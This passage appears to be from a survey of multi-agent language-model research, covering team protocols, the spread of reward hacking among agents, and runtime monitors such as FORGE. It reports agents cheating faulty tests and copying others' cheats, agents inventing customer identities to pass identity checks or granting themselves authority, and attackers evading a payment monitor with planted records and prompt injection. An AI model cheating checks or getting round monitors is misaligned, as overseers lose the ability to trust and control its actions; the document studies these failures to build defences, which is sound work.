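A separate language model graded every answer, giving 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. The pilot used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents and the two hardest of four difficulty levels. The sequential protocol scored 44% higher than the shared protocol, which gives agents the most autonomy.

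In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. It scored about 12% higher than the coordinator with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Agents that choose their own roles also invent new ones. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names during the experiments. If each of the eight may take any of those names, they can arrange themselves in about 4 × 10²⁹ ways, and they may invent another name in the next task. In MOISE+, a manager can check a new formation before adopting it because the specification lists every role with its duties. A manager can't check a role that an agent makes up during the task in this way, because nobody can write its duties in advance.

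Dochkina disrupted teams of 32 agents by removing random agents, removing the best-connected agent, or replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents. In each case, quality recovered within one step. But these teams used a preset communication network, so the result does not show that self-chosen roles caused the recovery.

### Role freedom or better information

Dochkina concludes that teams do best with a little fixed structure and free choice of roles. The scores do not separate the effect of choosing roles from the effect of seeing earlier work, because agents under the sequential protocol also read everything their predecessors have finished, whereas the coordinator's agents work in parallel from instructions. A fair test of role freedom would assign the roles but keep the sequential protocol's speaking order and visible work, and Dochkina reports no such test.

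The pilot gives some reason to think that what agents know about their colleagues' current work matters more than whether they choose their own roles. Three of the four protocols let agents choose their roles, and these came first, third and last. In the third and last, agents must guess what their colleagues are doing now from announced intentions or past tasks, so several agents may pick the same job.

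Another experiment comes closer to isolating the roles. Teams of eight worked once with fixed roles and once with free ones:

| Model | Fixed roles | Free roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only models above some capability threshold. Yet GLM-5 gained 12.2% from the sequential protocol, where its agents also chose their own roles. If free roles harm GLM-5, some other feature of that protocol more than made up for the harm. The obvious candidate is that agents could see the work of earlier agents. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and Dochkina gives no significance test for either change.

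Dochkina's explanation for the threshold also does not fully fit the results. Dochkina suggests that stronger models judge their own competence better and sit out tasks they cannot help with. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5's. But Dochkina also writes that models below the threshold sit out too often, which does not match GLM-5's low rate.

The grading adds further doubt, because the grader was a language model, which Dochkina acknowledges may favour long answers, and no people graded a sample for comparison. The last agent in a sequence sees all the earlier work, so it may write the full, smooth answers that such a grader scores highly. The 14% advantage over the coordinator held for three models with the same grader, so it is probably not chance, but it may partly reflect the grader's bias.

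### A team against one agent

None of the four protocols uses a single agent, so the scores leave open whether a team was worth having. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with one agent that had the same computing budget. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models, six sets of test tasks and five architectures. Apart from the single agent, these were:

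- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out work and checks it over several rounds;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with each other;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

The results for independent and centralised teams, each with three working agents, show how much depends on the task:

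| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

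The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. Financial analysis splits well among agents, because one can read company filings while others follow the news or study the business. Crafting tasks are not so easily split. A single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Their messages then used up budget that they needed for thinking.

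The best-supported pattern in the study is that teams stop helping once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. Both kinds of team did worse than the single agent on all three tasks in the table above that threshold. Results were mixed on the tasks below it.

These models were from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues later repeated the web research with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models. The best team beat a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with each Gemini model. Independent agents, which had done very badly at web research with the earlier models, beat a single agent with both Gemini models. The ranking of architectures may therefore change when the model changes.

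Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but companies don't have to use them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, whose agents used 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as an ordinary chat. A team allowed that many tokens might beat a single agent on tasks where Kim's teams did not.

Kim and colleagues varied who may communicate with whom and who checks the work, so their study provides little evidence about freedom to choose roles. The agents it calls "independent" are in fact restricted, because they cannot send messages.

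### Why 17.2 is not a ratio of failure probabilities

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, against 1.0 for a single agent. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each part is wrong with probability p, and the team fails if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. A single agent fails with probability p, so the ratio is:

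(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves this bound and gives an example with three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time. The team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the team fails about 14.3% of the time, or 1.43 times as often as one agent.

Kim's independent teams had three agents, so by this argument their ratio could not exceed 3. The argument depends on an agent being as reliable in a team as it is alone, which may be false here because each team member had fewer steps to work with. Even without that assumption, the ratio of the average failure rates is at most 1.87, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average and no team can fail more than 100%.

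The published success rates imply that independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, while centralised teams failed 53.7%, 1.01 times the single agent's rate. Central checking helped, but only by removing most of an 18% excess in failures.

Kim and colleagues estimate the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the record of each run, called a trace. They define it as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. This definition is hard to apply to agents that never communicate, and they counted no coordination failures among the independent teams. The measure also did not help predict success once they had accounted for other features of the teams.

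Some of the confusion comes from an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations. Banu, working from that version, describes the measure as a ratio of failure rates but warns readers not to put 17.2 into the formula. The later version, with 260 configurations, separates the two measures and gives a failure ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

### Robots that can switch each other on

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-RoCo*, tested whether agents can put together their own team. Two or three simulated robots have to place a cup and a mug on coasters, pack groceries into a bin, or sort cubes along a line. Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of autonomy:

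| Level | Who decides | Tasks GPT-5 completed |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One model controls every robot | 3 of 3 |
| Centralised, self-organised | One model controls every robot and can switch robots on and off | 3 of 3 |
| Decentralised | Each robot has its own model, and all are on | 0 of 3 |
| Self-organised | Each robot has its own model; one starts on and can switch on others | 2 of 3 |

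The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1, completed no tasks at the last two levels. GPT-5 did better when its robots could choose their partners than when all of them were active from the start, which is some evidence in favour of freedom. But there were only five runs per task, and the central model did at least as well throughout. The central model also saw the whole scene, while each separate robot saw only its own surroundings, so this comparison, like Dochkina's, can't separate the effect of control from the effect of information.

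Across all the models, only 7.09% of the agents' calls switched another robot on or off, and 96.42% of those switched one on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely ask for help and do not recognise when to switch a helper off.

The low share of calls is weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion, because a robot with two colleagues can switch on at most two and then has no reason to use the command again, however well it cooperates. The second half has better support, because GPT-5's robots did not switch a colleague off in any of the three tasks when they organised themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that idle robots waste tokens, but do not show that dismissing those robots would have helped to finish the task.

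Dochkina's agents seem much better at this, since many chose to sit out tasks, but their decision was easier. The sequential protocol prompts each agent in turn to decide whether it has anything to add, whereas a robot in Tool-RoCo has to think of dismissing another robot while choosing among eight or nine possible commands.

### How a cheat spreads through a team

The studies so far measure how well teams do their work, whereas Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured whether they follow a rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code that only satisfied particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they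 could not do the task as specified.

In the terms of the train station example, this norm is enforced, but the software is a faulty inspector. It accepts any program that passes the tests, so it accepts programs that cheat and rejects honest work.

Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

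Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These records had accumulated without intervention, so a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may simply have tempted the others. Vaid controlled for this by planting the records. One accepted cheat then raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

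Agents also carried cheating over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect stayed within a single conversation.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. No submission carried a label. The share of cheats among the other 191 agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. These results came from one programming problem. On the other problem Vaid tried, every agent followed the rule.

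In the analysis of norms by Ågotnes and colleagues, a designer works out how many agents may defect before a goal fails. But when agents affect each other's behaviour, the designer cannot fix the number of defectors in advance. In Vaid's networks, one cheat was followed by about 57 more. A system of 256 agents that tolerates 20 defectors could therefore fail even if it starts with only one known cheat.

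Misbehaviour also seems to have spread between agents in incidents outside the laboratory, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, though it is not yet clear how strongly.

### Rejections and warnings

Enforcement is supposed to deter others from breaking a rule. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", fewer agents copied it, but most still did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

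A competent reviewer did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, a language model read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, but 59 of those 172 agents still cheated. It is uncertain how many of the 59 were copying, because Vaid reports no comparison group that saw an empty record. Agents that had seen no cheat broke the rule in 0% to 44% of cases, depending on the experiment.

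Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. An accepted cheat may suggest to other agents that cheating is allowed, or it may show them a method they would not have found. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. The second explains why agents copy even rejected cheats, since every honest program fails the test and the cheat is their only working example.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came in time. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate experiment where agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat made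 almost no difference.

Vaid's results appear to contradict Kim's finding that a central checker limits the spread of errors, but the two systems differ in who sees rejected work. Kim's orchestrator stands between the agents, so a mistake it catches goes no further. Vaid's reviewer labels a cheat but leaves it where every agent can read it. A designer could remove rejected work from the record, which Vaid suggests as a future experiment.

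However, hiding work also prevents agents from building on it. Dochkina's best protocol, the sequential one, let agents read what their predecessors had finished, which is also how Vaid's cheats spread. Dochkina did not measure rule-breaking, so nobody knows whether the sequential protocol would spread cheats as readily as useful work.

### Different models and different measurements

The studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest:

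| Study | What it varied | Main models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina | Who chooses roles, and what agents can read | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, used in early 2026 | Grades from a language model |
| Kim and colleagues | Who communicates with whom | Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Tasks completed |
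| Zhang and colleagues | Who controls the robots and can switch them on | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 (2024–2025) | Tasks completed and commands used |
| Vaid | What agents see of each other's work | GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Rules broken |

Central control did worse than the sequential protocol in Dochkina's study but about as well as debate in Kim's, where its average success rate was 46.3%, compared with 47.7% for debate. Dochkina's central agent assigns the roles once and then lets the others work, while Kim's also reviews their results and can request more.

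The conflict over which models spread cheats is harder to explain. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse. They trained small models to cheat and gave those models' code to other agents as examples. Given ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

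Differences between model versions alone may explain much of this, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in only 17.4% of submissions in the same test. The kind of cheat also matters. With examples of a different kind, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 18.6%. Vaid likewise found that agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters, 48 times out of 84 against 11. A low rate for one model and one kind of cheat therefore does not reliably predict the rate for the next version or another kind of cheat. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced how many cheats a team delivered, but a separate reviewer sometimes rejected honest solutions.

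Even a perfect record in such a test gives only a limited guarantee. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. If it cheated in 3.5% of such cases, a run of 84 honest results would happen about one time in twenty. In a network of 256 agents, that rate would mean about nine cheats, and Vaid's networks started with one. To rule out a cheating rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 honest results in a row, and the result would apply only to that version of the model and that kind of task. A designer who needs the rule to hold every time has to check each action before it takes effect, as the fish market does with messages.

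## Checking the actions of language-model agents as they run

A language-model agent has no written plans for a model checker to explore. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call a language model a "black box" because its knowledge lies in the weights of a neural network. The agent's norms are also harder to check, because companies usually write them in ordinary language, and no model checker can test whether a system's state satisfies "be careful with personal data".

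Huget and colleagues allowed for everything the fish market's buyers might do. Doing the same for a language model with access to files, email and a web browser would leave little that could be proved about the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, describes verifying a whole system containing a language model before it runs as currently impractical, and recommends runtime verification as a complement.

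The designer can still check each action at the boundary where it takes effect, such as the tool call that sends an email, just as the fish market's software checks messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, place a similar check between negotiating language-model agents. This check controls the form of the agents' messages but not their strategy. In an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's exact valuation, one model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one.

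Many systems have no such boundary by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested four agent frameworks and found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in authorisation and no limits on the authority an agent can pass on.

### How FORGE decides

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect. It is designed to account for agents that may misunderstand their task or follow instructions an outsider has planted in a document.

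FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in an event graph, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A language model's message depends on the whole conversation history it received, and a tool's result depends on the call that produced it.

A plain log would not be enough when several agents work at once, because an event may appear earlier in the log without having reached the agent that acts. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds a logic on this distinction. Each agent checks a condition using only the events visible to it, and Bollig proves that the result matches the condition's formal meaning.

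Designers write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a database query language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It holds the action back and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event the action depends on.
3. It collects facts about the action, those events, and the identity and roles behind the request.
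4. It derives everything that follows from these facts under the rules.
5. It blocks the action if the result includes "Deny". Otherwise it releases the action if the result includes "Allow", and applies a preset default if the result includes neither.

After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

### A leak through a second agent

Suppose an organisation has the rule that information from a restricted record may not leave it, directly or through other agents. In Datalog, where ":-" means "if", the designer could write:

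Restricted(e) :- ReturnsRestrictedRecord(e).

Restricted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Restricted(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Restricted(a).

An event is restricted if it returns the contents of a restricted record, or if it depends on another restricted event. FORGE blocks any restricted event that sends something outside. This rule is a stricter version of an example from Palumbo and colleagues, which blocks such an event only if untrusted text has also influenced it.

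Now suppose a personnel agent reads the salary file and briefs another agent, which writes to suppliers:

| Event | Depends on | Judged alone | Under the recursive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Personnel agent requests the salary file | – | Allowed, since this agent may read it | Not restricted |
| 2. File system returns the file | 1 | Allowed | Restricted |
| 3. Personnel agent sends a summary to the letter-writing agent | 2 | Allowed, since the summary stays inside | Restricted through event 2 |
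| 4. Letter-writing agent tries to email a supplier | 3 | Allowed, since this agent never opened the file | Restricted through event 3, so FORGE blocks it |

The definition of "restricted" is recursive, so it covers a chain of any length. Without recursion, the designer would have to fix a maximum number of steps, and the rule would not cover a chain with one more go-between. The calculation always ends because the graph is finite.

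Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, measured how many forbidden actions a check misses when it examines each piece of a record separately. They split protected records between agents so that no single message contained a whole record. Another agent then combined the pieces and proposed a forbidden use. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses.

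The researchers arranged these splits deliberately, so the figures do not show how common such leaks are. When language models wrote the messages themselves, the last agent recovered a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases. A combined check can also fail to identify which record the pieces belong to. When the researchers spread a record across as many agents as possible, the check failed in this way in 19 of 168 cases and did not stop the action.

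FORGE's label follows the arrows in the graph, so it does not depend on recognising the text. However, it tracks possible influence rather than content. Once the letter-writing agent has the salary summary in its history, every later message it writes is treated as depending on that summary, so the rule above would block even an email about opening hours.

### Approvals, roles and duties

The same graph can show whether an agent has permission to act. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a team of language-model agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent may query the US drug-label database only with a supervisor's approval, and only for a user with the right role. FORGE checks the credentials for each query, so a user can lose access during a run. Each approval covers one session of one agent.

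An agent has a reason to ask for approval if it needs that approval for something it is trying to do. Palumbo and colleagues used the same approach to turn a coding agent's duty to scan its code into a ban on publishing unscanned code. The agent cannot publish until a security scan has covered every edit. A scan run before the latest edits does not count, because it does not depend on them.

This does not work for duties that fall due after the agent has got what it requested. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that enforces such duties. For example, it can permit an agent to install software on the condition that the agent then notifies the head of security. It sets a deadline for the notification and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

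AgenticRei also handles changing categories. A ban on reading protected health information applies to every type of record listed in that category, so the hospital can add "children's cancer records" without rewriting the ban. If two rules conflict, a further rule determines which has priority.

### Task success and delay

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues count a success only if the monitor blocks a forbidden use and allows a matching permitted use, because a monitor that blocked everything would prevent every breach. A filter based only on the type of information never succeeded, because it could not distinguish two records of the same type with different permissions. Identifying the particular record and enforcing the decision in software raised the success rate to about 99%.

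Palumbo and colleagues report rule-breaking and task success separately. In the table, the arrows show the change when FORGE is switched on:

| Test | Rule-breaking | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential files | 5 of 5 attacks succeeded → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| MALADE | 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
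| Airline customer service | – | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service | – | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% of attacks succeeded → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether text planted in tool results can divert an agent from its task. The table shows the results for agents that also received regular reminders of the user's request.

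The check itself took less than a millisecond in the airline test, even with 32 agents running at once. In MALADE, most of the delay came from agents having to ask for approval and try again after FORGE blocked them.

FORGE's guarantee follows from its design, so having only five runs does not weaken it as it would weaken a guarantee based on sampling, like the one for the teams in Vaid's experiments. It holds provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before taking effect and that the recorded facts are accurate and complete. Most of the remaining 0.9% of attacks in AgentDojo were attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still counted. The others, about 0.2% of all attacks, involved the agent's final written answer, which did not pass through the monitor.

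On AgentDojo, FORGE was also tested with a stricter policy, which blocked important actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text, because that text might have influenced them. Agents completed only 33.2% of their tasks under this policy, and it stopped hardly any more attacks than the policy in the table. The policy in the table checks where the details of each action, such as the recipient of a payment, came from, and lets agents complete many more tasks.

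Blocking helped agents complete customer-service tasks. The agents had the company's rules in their prompts with or without FORGE, but sometimes broke them. An agent that books the wrong thing will probably fail the task, but if FORGE blocks the booking and explains why, the agent can correct itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in the airline test, where its success rate fell slightly with FORGE, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

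### Release domains that change during a mission

A rule may also depend on a structure that changes while the agents work. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, study this in simulated defence staff work, with an agent that plans medical evacuations. Each computer belongs to a release domain, such as "medical" or "partner", which determines what information it may hold. Casualty records may move between domains, but only to permitted ones. The spatial rule is:

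No casualty record is in a forbidden domain, and no path of open channels leads from a record to one.

Suppose a medical server holds a record and has an open channel to a coalition hospital, which may receive the record. The agent then asks to open a channel from the hospital to a partner's computer, which may not receive it. No record has moved, and the new channel does not connect to the medical server, but it would complete a path from the record to a forbidden domain. The monitor tries each call on a copy of its model of the mission, so it finds this path and refuses the call.

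The monitor searches the current network at each relevant call, because a list of forbidden routes compiled before the mission would be out of date as soon as someone opened a new channel. This also works in an open system, because the search needs only the network's current state. However, the monitor guarantees nothing about a later call until an agent makes it.

Separate monitors check location, the order and timing of events, and the content of texts. Each gives one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, and violated. The overall verdict is the worst of the three. "Presumably" means that the verdict is based on a guess, such as a match with a list of suspicious words. The designer decides whether a presumed violation blocks the action or is referred to a person.

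In one of FORGE's deployments, an assistant is allowed to tell a manager when the user is free but not why. Another language model checks the reply for reasons, such as a doctor's appointment. FORGE treats that model's answer as fact, so if the model misses a reason, FORGE lets the reply through.

Some rules apply only in certain places. For instance, an aircraft with medical markings may not carry ammunition across the front line. Crossing the line is lawful in itself, so the aircraft's position only determines whether the rule applies, and the other monitors then check whether it has been broken.

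Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested the monitors on nine sequences of calls that each led to a violation:

| Check | Violations that got through | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each call on its own, with no history | 67% | 33% |
| Any one of the three monitors | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of monitors | 33% | 0% |
| All three, blocking only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |

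The researchers wrote both the rules and the violations, and they acknowledge that this will make the results look better than they should. The text monitor only looks for listed words, so a paraphrase could also get past it.

They found more serious gaps when they tested the enforcement. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without going through the location check, and the agent could grant itself an authority that a rule required it to obtain. The rules were correct but did not cover every way of producing the same effect. The researchers sent the three tools through the check and made the monitor ignore any authority the agent had issued.

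### False alarms and missing records

A monitor also depends on what the record contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a monitor to existing records from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of attacks whose steps look harmless individually. The monitor uses five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

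| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The false alarms arise mainly because, in the AgentDojo records, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn in which to approve an action. The rules therefore fired on every action of a risky type, as a simple keyword list would have done. In banking tasks, they fired on 79.2% of harmless runs because those tasks involve making payments.

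A rule that flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in the account's earlier data did better than a rule against all unapproved payments. It reduced false alarms in banking from 44% to 24%, although detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%.

But an attacker may be able to write to that history. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the monitor to trust a name only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the evasions that had succeeded in the test, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

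A history-based rule cannot check information that nobody recorded. Neither benchmark contains real times, so the researchers could not test deadlines on either. They propose a format with twelve fields for each event, including its time, source and approval. Approvals are not inherently hard to record, since 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, contain one before the agent changes anything.

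The study replayed old runs without blocking anything, so it does not show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal.

### Checking plans before they run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and compares checks made before, during and after a run. A check before the run can reject a plan before it does any harm, but it requires a workflow that is finite and fixed in advance. AgentProof, one of the surveyed tools, checks such workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found structural defects in 27% of the 18 workflows its developers tested.

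Most agents, however, plan as they go. A runtime monitor can follow them, but its guarantee covers only the next action or a few steps. A check after the run can find the cause of a failure but cannot prevent it.

Designers can combine these methods because the rules stay fixed even if the agents' plans change. VeriGuard, another tool in the survey, proves properties of a policy in advance and then uses the policy as a monitor. A designer can also search FORGE's Datalog rules for contradictions before any agent starts. Both approaches apply some of the earlier design-time methods to the rules instead of the language model.

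### Rules written in prose

Someone still has to turn the organisation's written norms into formal rules. A language model can do this, but Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text.

Their own airline policy shows how formalising a rule can change its meaning. An agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a reservation. The formal version accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation and does not tie it to a particular reservation. A customer's "yes" to one change could therefore satisfy the rule for another they have not agreed to.

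For the salary rule, the designer similarly has to decide whether an average of a thousand salaries is still restricted, and whether saving a file with an outside storage company counts as sending it. If "ExternalSend" covers only email, FORGE will enforce the rule exactly as written and still allow the upload.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, so a grammar check would have accepted most of the wrong translations. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and newer models may do better.

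### When blocking leaves the task unfinished

Even a correct rule that covers every channel only blocks actions, and as in the resource institution, blocking does not get the task done. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) measured the gap between blocking violations and completing tasks safely in simulated airline and retail service. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. In many of the unsafe completions, the agents invented customer identities to get past a required identity check.

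These results seem to conflict with those of FORGE, whose airline agents improved under similar conditions. The most obvious difference is the models. Sah used the fairly small GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, while Palumbo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The policies and feedback also differed, so the two studies cannot show how much of the gap is due to the models.

Another approach helps the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, also in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, steers the model towards a compliant tool call while the model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

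Sometimes no permitted action would finish the task. In 400 simulated evacuation missions, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues used a simple scripted planner that did not know the release rules. Without the monitors, the planner broke the rules in 77% of missions and delivered the casualty record in all 400. With the monitors, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the 60 missions that failed, no permitted facility was within reach, so a better planner could not have delivered the record either. The monitors check only the call the agent is about to make, so staff would have had to search a model of the network to find this out before the mission began.
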